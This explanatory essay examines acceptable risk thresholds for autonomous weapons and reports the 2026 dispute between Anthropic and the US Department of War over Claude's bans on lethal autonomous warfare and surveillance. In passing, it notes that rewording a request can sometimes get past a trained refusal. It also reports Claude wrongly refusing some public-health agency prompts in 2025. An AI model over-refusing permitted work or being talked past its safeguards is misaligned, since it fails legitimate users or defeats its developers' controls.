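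By that reasoning, a commander who chose the bold setting and lost five drones should answer for the loss if the table was accurate and the choice was foolish in the circumstances. If the table put the chance of such a loss at 15 percent when it was really 40, the developers who supplied the figure should answer for it. If no sensible commander would ever have used the bold setting, much of the blame belongs to the official who approved it for the menu. The system would therefore have to record who chose the setting, when, and what figures they saw.

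## How safe is safe enough for a machine that uses force?

A 5 percent cap on the chance of attacking a civilian convoy would hold at every setting a commander could choose, but someone has to justify 5 percent rather than 1 or 0.01 percent. People who judge other dangerous machines use four standards: whether the machine is as safe as a human doing the same job, whether its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, whether its risk is below a fixed number, or whether the people exposed to the risk accept it.

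### As good as a human

Self-driving cars have a measurable safety target in the record of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, puts the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as for false alarms, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar principle in European transport regulation, called GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

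Developers could compare the hypothetical drone with the aircrews who already do its job by showing both the same 3,000 vehicles on a test range and counting the mistakes. But the test would not measure how often aircrews make mistakes in war, and the records are poor. In the campaign against Islamic State, the human force had killed over 1,000 civilians by April 2016 according to independent monitors, but 21 according to the Pentagon. A drone fleet that had killed 500 would have been much safer than the human force by the first count and more than 20 times as deadly by the second.

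Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance altogether as a standard for military AI, partly because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. Equal average error rates can hide that difference. Suppose aircrews and drones both make 100 wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions. Commanders could learn from the crews' first few mistakes, whereas the drones might make all of theirs on one day, after a faulty software update. This is a good reason to compare the worst days as well as the averages, but a weaker reason to ignore human performance, because a weapon that makes more mistakes than the crews it replaces is hard to defend by any standard.

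### As low as reasonably practicable

British duty holders follow the rule "as low as reasonably practicable", which often operates between two fixed limits. For British nuclear power, according to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must add further safeguards unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

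The nuclear limits protect each person rather than an average, which is worth copying. Suppose the same 980 drivers use the drone's search area all year, the drone flies 100 missions at its stricter setting, and every false alarm kills a driver. Each driver then has about a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, nearly a thousand times the British limit. But a power plant's neighbours use its electricity, vote for the government that regulates it and live at known addresses. This may not be true of the people near a launcher, some of whom may be refugees who arrived that morning.

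The downside of a safeguard is also harder to judge for a weapon. A safeguard at a nuclear plant mostly costs money, while a more cautious drone may let a launcher survive and fire. Suppose a second look from another angle would cut wrongful attacks from 1 to 0.5 per mission but let 2 more launchers escape. In an ordinary comparison, the second look is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is more than 4 times as bad as a surviving launcher. If "grossly disproportionate" means that the downside must be at least three times the benefit, the developers have to add the second look as long as a wrongful attack is more than about 1.3 times as bad.

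The rule therefore favours safety, but someone still has to judge how bad each error is. Someone also has to choose the factor of three, which supports a criticism reported by Koessler and colleagues that the rule is vague. Other critics say it makes people too cautious and stifles innovation.

### A fixed number

Under American aviation's fixed limit, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to Koessler and colleagues. Engineers measure how often parts fail and add backups, rather than flying billions of test hours to prove that an aircraft meets the limit. If three independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion.

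This method works well for the drone's engine, flight controls and missile release, but not for its classifier, because backups trained on the same pictures would share many of its mistakes. If officials applied the aviation limit to wrongful attacks, a drone that passed 980 vehicles in two hours would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about 1 in 500 billion, compared with 1 in 1,000 at the stricter setting. The limit would therefore effectively ban autonomous attacks wherever there is civilian traffic.

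Engineers also set fixed limits on how often protective devices may fail. Khlaaf and West describe a scale of "safety integrity levels". A level 1 device fails 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and a level 4 device fails 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the time. An abort command that stopped 90 percent of wrongful attacks would only just reach level 1. The scale works better for the radio link and software behind the command, which testers can trigger thousands of times, than for the operator who has to notice the mistake.

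### What the affected public accepts

Someone must also have the right to choose a fixed limit. The engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, because people accept risks of that size in daily life. As Khlaaf and West recount, Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society's representatives decide whether to accept them.

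Starr also saw that people do not simply add up harm. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for one day each, but many people would consider the year-long disability worse. Similarly, they might object more to a drone that kept attacking fuel tankers than to one that put every driver at a slight risk, even if both killed the same number of people.

Public acceptance is the hardest of the four standards to apply to weapons, because the people in danger often live in another country. Surveys measure what citizens think of military AI in general, not what people in a war zone think of the drones overhead. Surveying those civilians might not help much, because they could reasonably reject every weapon aimed at their country, and their answers would then not show which weapons were safer.

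### Can a wrongful killing by a machine be permissible?

If the people in the search area will never agree to the risk, it may seem that someone must be to blame whenever the drone kills one of them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies may not use autonomous weapons, because no designer, commander or machine would be a fair target for blame when one killed unjustly. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that some of these killings could be permissible failures. Their argument runs as follows:

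1. Every engineered system has a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have, given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed.
2. If people build and use a system to that standard and it still fails, nobody is to blame.
3. An autonomous weapon is an engineered system, and its tolerance level includes how reliably it attacks only combatants.
4. That level can be short of perfection if the weapon puts the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if the risk is as low as technology allows.
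5. A weapon that meets both conditions may therefore sometimes kill a civilian without anyone being to blame.

Simpson and Müller support the first two steps with the example of a bridge. If an engineer builds it to the required standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, the deaths are nobody's fault, because the money needed to prevent them would have done more good elsewhere. Someone who is not to blame can still be responsible in other ways. For example, a company that sells a malaria drug with rare but serious side effects may owe the victims compensation even if selling the drug is justified.

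They also deny that a robot's partial autonomy excuses the people who send it. They think someone who deploys an unreliable robot is responsible for the killings that follow, just as someone who arms a child soldier is. If a robot that has met its tolerance level kills a civilian, they compare the death to that of a worker killed when someone diverts a runaway trolley to save five others. The death infringes the victim's right not to be attacked but does not violate it, because the decision that led to it was permissible.

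A tolerance level is a rate, so a single death cannot show whether a weapon meets it. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with a weapon that attacks 1 noncombatant for every 100 combatants, though they do not recommend that figure. At its stricter setting, the hypothetical drone attacks about 1 other vehicle for every 105 launchers in the smaller zone, but about 1 for every 14 over the whole area. Whether the drone meets a tolerance level can therefore depend on where it is used.

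### Is the risk fair to people who gain nothing from it?

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. An army that sends robots protects its own soldiers but exposes the other side's civilians to a new risk, which they never agreed to and seem to gain nothing from. The philosopher James Lenman holds that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person exposed, instead of merely reducing the total risk. Simpson and Müller accept this principle and test it on four policies for 20 million people, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. Without any policy, 40 people would die on average.

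| Policy | Risk to each person | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is unfair to the million people whose risk rises fivefold. Critics think autonomous weapons resemble F. Simpson and Müller answer that the weapons resemble G, because the right comparison is with a war fought by humans, not with peace. If robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers, civilians benefit, just as villagers benefit from a dam that might burst but is less dangerous than the floods it prevents. Policy H would be fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller consider it unavailable because robots remove the risk to one side's soldiers but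 cannot remove it for the other side's civilians.

This answer assumes that the war would happen anyway. Suppose a civilian has a 2 percent chance of being wrongly killed in a war fought by humans and a 1 percent chance in one fought with robots. If a government becomes more willing to fight because it no longer fears losing soldiers, and the chance of war rises from 30 to 70 percent, the civilian's overall risk rises from 0.6 to 0.7 percent. Simpson and Müller call this kind of objection serious and do not claim to have answered it.

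The average number of wrongful attacks can also fall while the risk rises for some people. Suppose human crews have a 0.2 percent chance of wrongly attacking each of the 980 other vehicles, for an average of about 2 wrongful attacks per mission. The drone halves that risk for 900 vehicles but triples it for the remaining 80, which are fuel tankers that look like launchers. The average falls to about 1.4, but the tanker drivers are in the position of the unlucky million in policy F. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list groups for whom such differences are likely, including people with disabilities and people who cannot afford to leave. Under Lenman's principle, developers would have to show that the risk falls for each such group.

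An army may also have an option closer to policy H. It could send a scout to confirm that a vehicle is a launcher, which would endanger the scout but protect drivers. Blanchard and colleagues note that in just war theory the duty of "due care" obliges soldiers to accept more risk to themselves to reduce the risk to noncombatants. Simpson and Müller require the risk to be as low as technology allows, but a scout is not a technology, so an army could meet their condition without sending one, keeping its soldiers safer but leaving civilians at greater risk.

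The fairness premise is therefore most convincing when a weapon replaces human forces in a war already under way, in a place with few civilians. Simpson and Müller regard air combat, the deep sea, space and nearly uninhabited land as the clearest cases. They admit that it is hard to know whether robots would be safer than soldiers in other settings, and that other objections could still rule the weapons out. They accept that the law might hold someone liable for every wrongful killing, even when no one is to blame, because this would give armies a strong reason to prevent such killings.

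### A risk matrix and a forum to set the limits

Blanchard and colleagues want governments to agree on how much risk from autonomous weapons is tolerable. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Assessors consider the hazard (such as a drone's missiles and its classifier), who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what responses could reduce the harm, such as an abort command. They then read the level of risk from a matrix.

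| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Like the grid in the *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, this matrix is too crude for rare disasters. It rates a 1 percent chance of a wrongful attack per mission as low even if the harm is major, while the American military's matrix rates it as high. Blanchard and colleagues present their matrix as a starting point and cite ways to refine it, such as continuous scales. They would also correct for weak evidence, which could move an unlikely event up one likelihood band and change the rating for a major harm from low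 to high.

The matrix measures how large a risk is, not whether anyone should accept it. To decide that, Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

(I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

I is how much the weapon interferes with a principle such as protecting civilians, C is how important the military purpose is in the particular case, and W₁ and W₂ are the general weights that people give to the principle and the purpose. A higher result is a stronger reason to protect the principle. If the weights are equal and using the drone near a town scores 4 for interference and 2 for importance, the result is 2, which favours keeping the drone away. Blanchard and colleagues decline to give real numbers because there is no consensus and people might see any figures as arbitrary.

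Instead, they would leave the tolerable level of risk to a forum of many parties, including armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations. They doubt that it would be easy to decide who belongs to it. A national regulator serves a known public, but autonomous weapons cross borders, and there is no obvious global community whose agreement would make a limit legitimate. A government that exports drones and a village they may one day fly over would both have a claim to take part, but only the government is likely to be represented. Even if the forum agreed on a limit, states would still need a way to check that others kept to it.

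### Have AI companies taken over the decision?

Khlaaf and West argue that technologists are already making this choice without any such forum. In their view, AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have used fears of an arms race with China and of speculative catastrophes to justify looser limits, including for military AI. They also accuse companies of borrowing terms from safety engineering and changing their meaning. For example, a "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, judged against a limit that comes from elsewhere. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set that limit, so the company decides the standard it has to meet.

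The obvious reply is that no public body had set limits for the companies to take over. Khlaaf and West themselves say that legislatures and other rule-making bodies have yet to agree on tolerances for AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds.

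That reply explains why companies set their own limits, but it does not justify letting them decide how much danger other people should face. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but still consider regulators the most legitimate people to define them. The critique also has a weakness. Khlaaf and West urge armed forces to return to established military thresholds and cite MIL-STD-882 as an example, but that standard sets no maximum risk, and there is no earlier threshold for wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons.

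### The limits AI developers state

AI companies' own safety limits matter here because their models are now used in military systems, as Anthropic's Claude was alongside Maven. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies in December 2025. All 12 scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of it would be acceptable. The scores measure only what companies publish, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests.

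Most of these policies use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but risk also depends on who can use the model and what defences exist. Some companies also compare their models' risks with those of competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that these shifting comparisons could let the total risk rise unnoticed.

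More recent evidence shows little convergence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause in development, though Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change at length. In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's new policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's threshold depended on what a model could do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm it might add. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage each successful attack would do. They could produce only illustrative figures for cyberattacks, and found too little evidence to set a minimum for biological weapons.

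Laws in California and New York require companies to address catastrophic risks, defined as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. But if a model helped to misidentify a lorry and the driver was killed as a result, the harm would fall far below both that threshold and OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Officers cannot use either definition to determine how often a model may be wrong about a target.

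## Who decides when a company and a military customer set different limits?

A company can forbid an army to use its model for targeting even if it has never said how often the model may be wrong about a target. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US Department of War use its language model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by labelling the company a risk to national security, and the dispute went to court in 2026.

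### How a supplier can limit use after a sale

Suppliers can write a ban into the contract or require customers to follow a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the supplier maintains. They can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a technical lock that blocks a use even if the model would have allowed it.

| Limit | What stops a forbidden use | Can a commander change it? |
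|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The risk of a lawsuit or of losing the supplier | No, but the department's contracting officials can renegotiate it |
| Usage policy | The same, if the contract makes the policy binding | No, but the supplier can grant an exception |
| Trained refusal | The model declines the request | Not reliably, although rewording a request sometimes works |
| Technical lock | Other software or hardware blocks the action | Only if the supplier hands over the controls |

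A commander can always forbid more than the supplier does, but can rarely permit more.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the military's usage policy for Claude as a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see these scores, and they do not affect the model's behaviour.

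Trained refusals did cause trouble once, in 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

### From contract talks to a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that banned both disputed uses. With those terms in place, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

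That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. The department then made its demand a general rule. In a January 2026 memorandum, it told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July, and said the department must use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

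The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who could rule out a use, rather than about a planned operation.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

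Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning, his chief negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

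Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January.

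Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it, and had never asked for an approval role. It added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. If his account is accurate, Anthropic would have had a say in a few operations, but only those that its terms otherwise ruled out.

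### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. That case involved a 2010 law on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The court found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it.

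On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company had good intentions, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The department's push for the latest models makes it more dependent on these training decisions.

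Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deceptive sabotage and not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

The 2018 designation remained in force in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

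Anthropic might not regain the military's business even if it wins in court. By September the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has not asked either court to make the Pentagon buy from it, and both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The courts have therefore been deciding how far the Pentagon can punish a company that refuses its terms, not whether the two bans were wise.

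### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. As the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department with AI. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He was criticising a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

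If the reports are right, Anthropic relied on a written ban that it could not enforce, while the other company relied on a safety layer. A safety layer is a technical limit, so it can work without the customer's cooperation, but it may also block a legitimate request at a bad moment. The Pentagon objected to the written ban, even though an officer would find a safety layer harder to override.

The Pentagon is a customer of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, but some of their employees filed court briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had meanwhile begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

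A model may be unfit for a use even if its supplier does not object to that use. The California court noted that language models in general can behave in ways their trainers did not intend, especially when they act with little supervision. If a military customer switches to a supplier that does not object, the new model may have the same weakness.

### Why the customer should decide

Amodei himself wrote that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Presidents, ministers and officers answer to voters, legislatures and courts for the use of force, while a company's directors answer mainly to its owners.

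The supplier also cannot see the operation. After the missile strike on the school in Minab, Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A company with so little information cannot judge whether a particular use would save lives or cause deaths.

Commanders also need to know that their tools will be available. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". If a launcher will stay in place for ten minutes, a call to the supplier could take that long. A large operation may also depend on software from dozens of companies, and an officer could hardly keep track of a different list of bans for each.

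These are good reasons to reject exceptions made by telephone, but weaker reasons to reject a ban that everyone knows about in advance. A commander who knows Claude is unavailable for autonomous weapons can plan to use something else, just as commanders plan around a missile that does not work in fog.

### Why the supplier should decide

The supplier usually knows more than the customer does about how its system fails. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. The company believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians.

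A promise to use a system lawfully does not resolve that concern, because the law sets a minimum standard for conduct and does not describe what a machine can safely do. No law forbids a 9 g turn, but the turn is still unsafe in an aircraft whose wings break at 7 g. The law of war likewise sets no maximum error rate for a classifier, so it can be lawful to use a system for a task it does badly.

This argument supports only one of Anthropic's two bans well. The ban on surveillance was partly about reliability, because the company worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, and that dropping the bans would contradict its "deeply held values". Engineers who understand a model's errors have no special authority on how much privacy citizens should have.

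A supplier's knowledge also has gaps. Anthropic does not see how Claude performs in military use, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own tests before approving each new model. A company may be too cautious because it fears bad publicity, or not cautious enough because it wants the contract.

At the May hearing, two of the three appeals judges suggested that this same unpredictability of AI, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

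### A lawful mission that the maker thinks is unsafe

Suppose a company supplies the hypothetical drone's classifier, and an army wants to use it in snow. The commander has chosen the stricter setting and the smaller zone, which contains 15 launchers and 100 other vehicles. Military lawyers have approved the mission. The classifier's usual false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, but the company has recorded 4 false alarms in 200 trials in snow, or 2 percent. The company says the classifier is not fit for those conditions.

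If the drone still detects 70 percent of launchers, the mission compares with one in ordinary conditions as follows.

| Conditions | Launchers attacked | Wrongful attacks | Worth flying unless one wrongful attack is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 0.1 | 105 surviving launchers |
| Snow | 10.5 | 2 | About 5 surviving launchers |

A commander who thinks a wrongful attack is 10 times as bad as a surviving launcher would approve the mission based on the ordinary figures but cancel it based on the snow figures. If the launchers were about to fire on a crowded city, the same commander might consider a wrongful attack only 3 times as bad and approve the mission in snow too.

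The company cannot know that the city is in danger, and the commander cannot know about the 2 percent unless the company reports it. If the company bans use in snow, it may prevent a mission that would save many lives. If the contract permits any lawful use and nobody tells the commander about the snow trials, the commander may fly a mission they would otherwise have cancelled. In this case, it is better for the company to disclose its results and for the commander to decide.

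The company's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With only 200 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent, so the figure in the last column could be anywhere from 19 down to 2. At a ratio of 3, the commander would be right to fly across most of that range but wrong at the highest false-alarm rates.

The company has a better claim to refuse when it cannot estimate the error rate at all. Suppose the army wants a general-purpose language model to choose the drone's targets, and the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is unpredictable. A commander who accepts that risk is guessing at its size, so holding the commander accountable does little to protect the people under the drone. Anthropic's objection seems closer to this case, since the court's description of its emails includes reasons for doubting Claude but no error rate. On Bo's account, the company's programmers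 might also count as reckless if they ignored a serious fault they knew about.

### What could settle such conflicts?

Tests can settle the factual part of the disagreement. If the army and the company ran 3,000 trials in snow without a false alarm, the company would have little reason to object. If they found 60 false alarms, the army would have a much firmer estimate of the false alarm rate, at 2 percent.

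For this to work, the company and the military have to share information with each other. The Pentagon's evaluators currently test Claude with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests and only responds to the department's feedback. The department could share fuller results with suppliers' staff who have security clearances, as some of Anthropic's do.

Fear of punishment could discourage suppliers from sharing bad results. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the department's action could discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The appeals court's majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. By that reasoning, a supplier that warns the Pentagon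 about risks without prohibiting any uses should be safe from punishment, but a cautious company lawyer might not rely on the ruling.

The two sides could also agree on limits before purchase. For the drone, the contract would list the conditions in which the company had tested the classifier and the error rate in each. The army could use the classifier outside those conditions only if a named official accepted the risk in writing, as the Pentagon's safety standard already requires for high-risk hazards. The army would keep the final decision, but it could not later deny that it had known the risk of using the classifier in snow.

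The parties would need to renew such an agreement with every new model, and either side could still change its mind. The Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's two bans for more than a year before it demanded their removal. A contract should therefore also specify what happens if the parties can no longer agree. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the government allowed six months for the change. Agreeing on a six-month notice period at the start would have protected military users without a blacklisting.

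Legislators should decide whether a government uses AI to watch its own citizens, because tests and rated conditions cannot settle that question. A law would bind every supplier and agency, whereas a customer can get around one company's ban by finding a more willing seller. Legislators could also decide whether openly refusing a use makes a company a supply chain risk. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the examples Congress gave when it passed the 2018 law were a Russian software company and two Chinese telecommunications firms. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, so European legislators have left the same gap.

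The White House's order to update Directive 3000.09 offers a quicker route. The Pentagon could use the new text to require suppliers to disclose known failures and commanders to respond to them. But the directive is the Pentagon's own rule, so it could later weaken those requirements without asking its suppliers or Congress.
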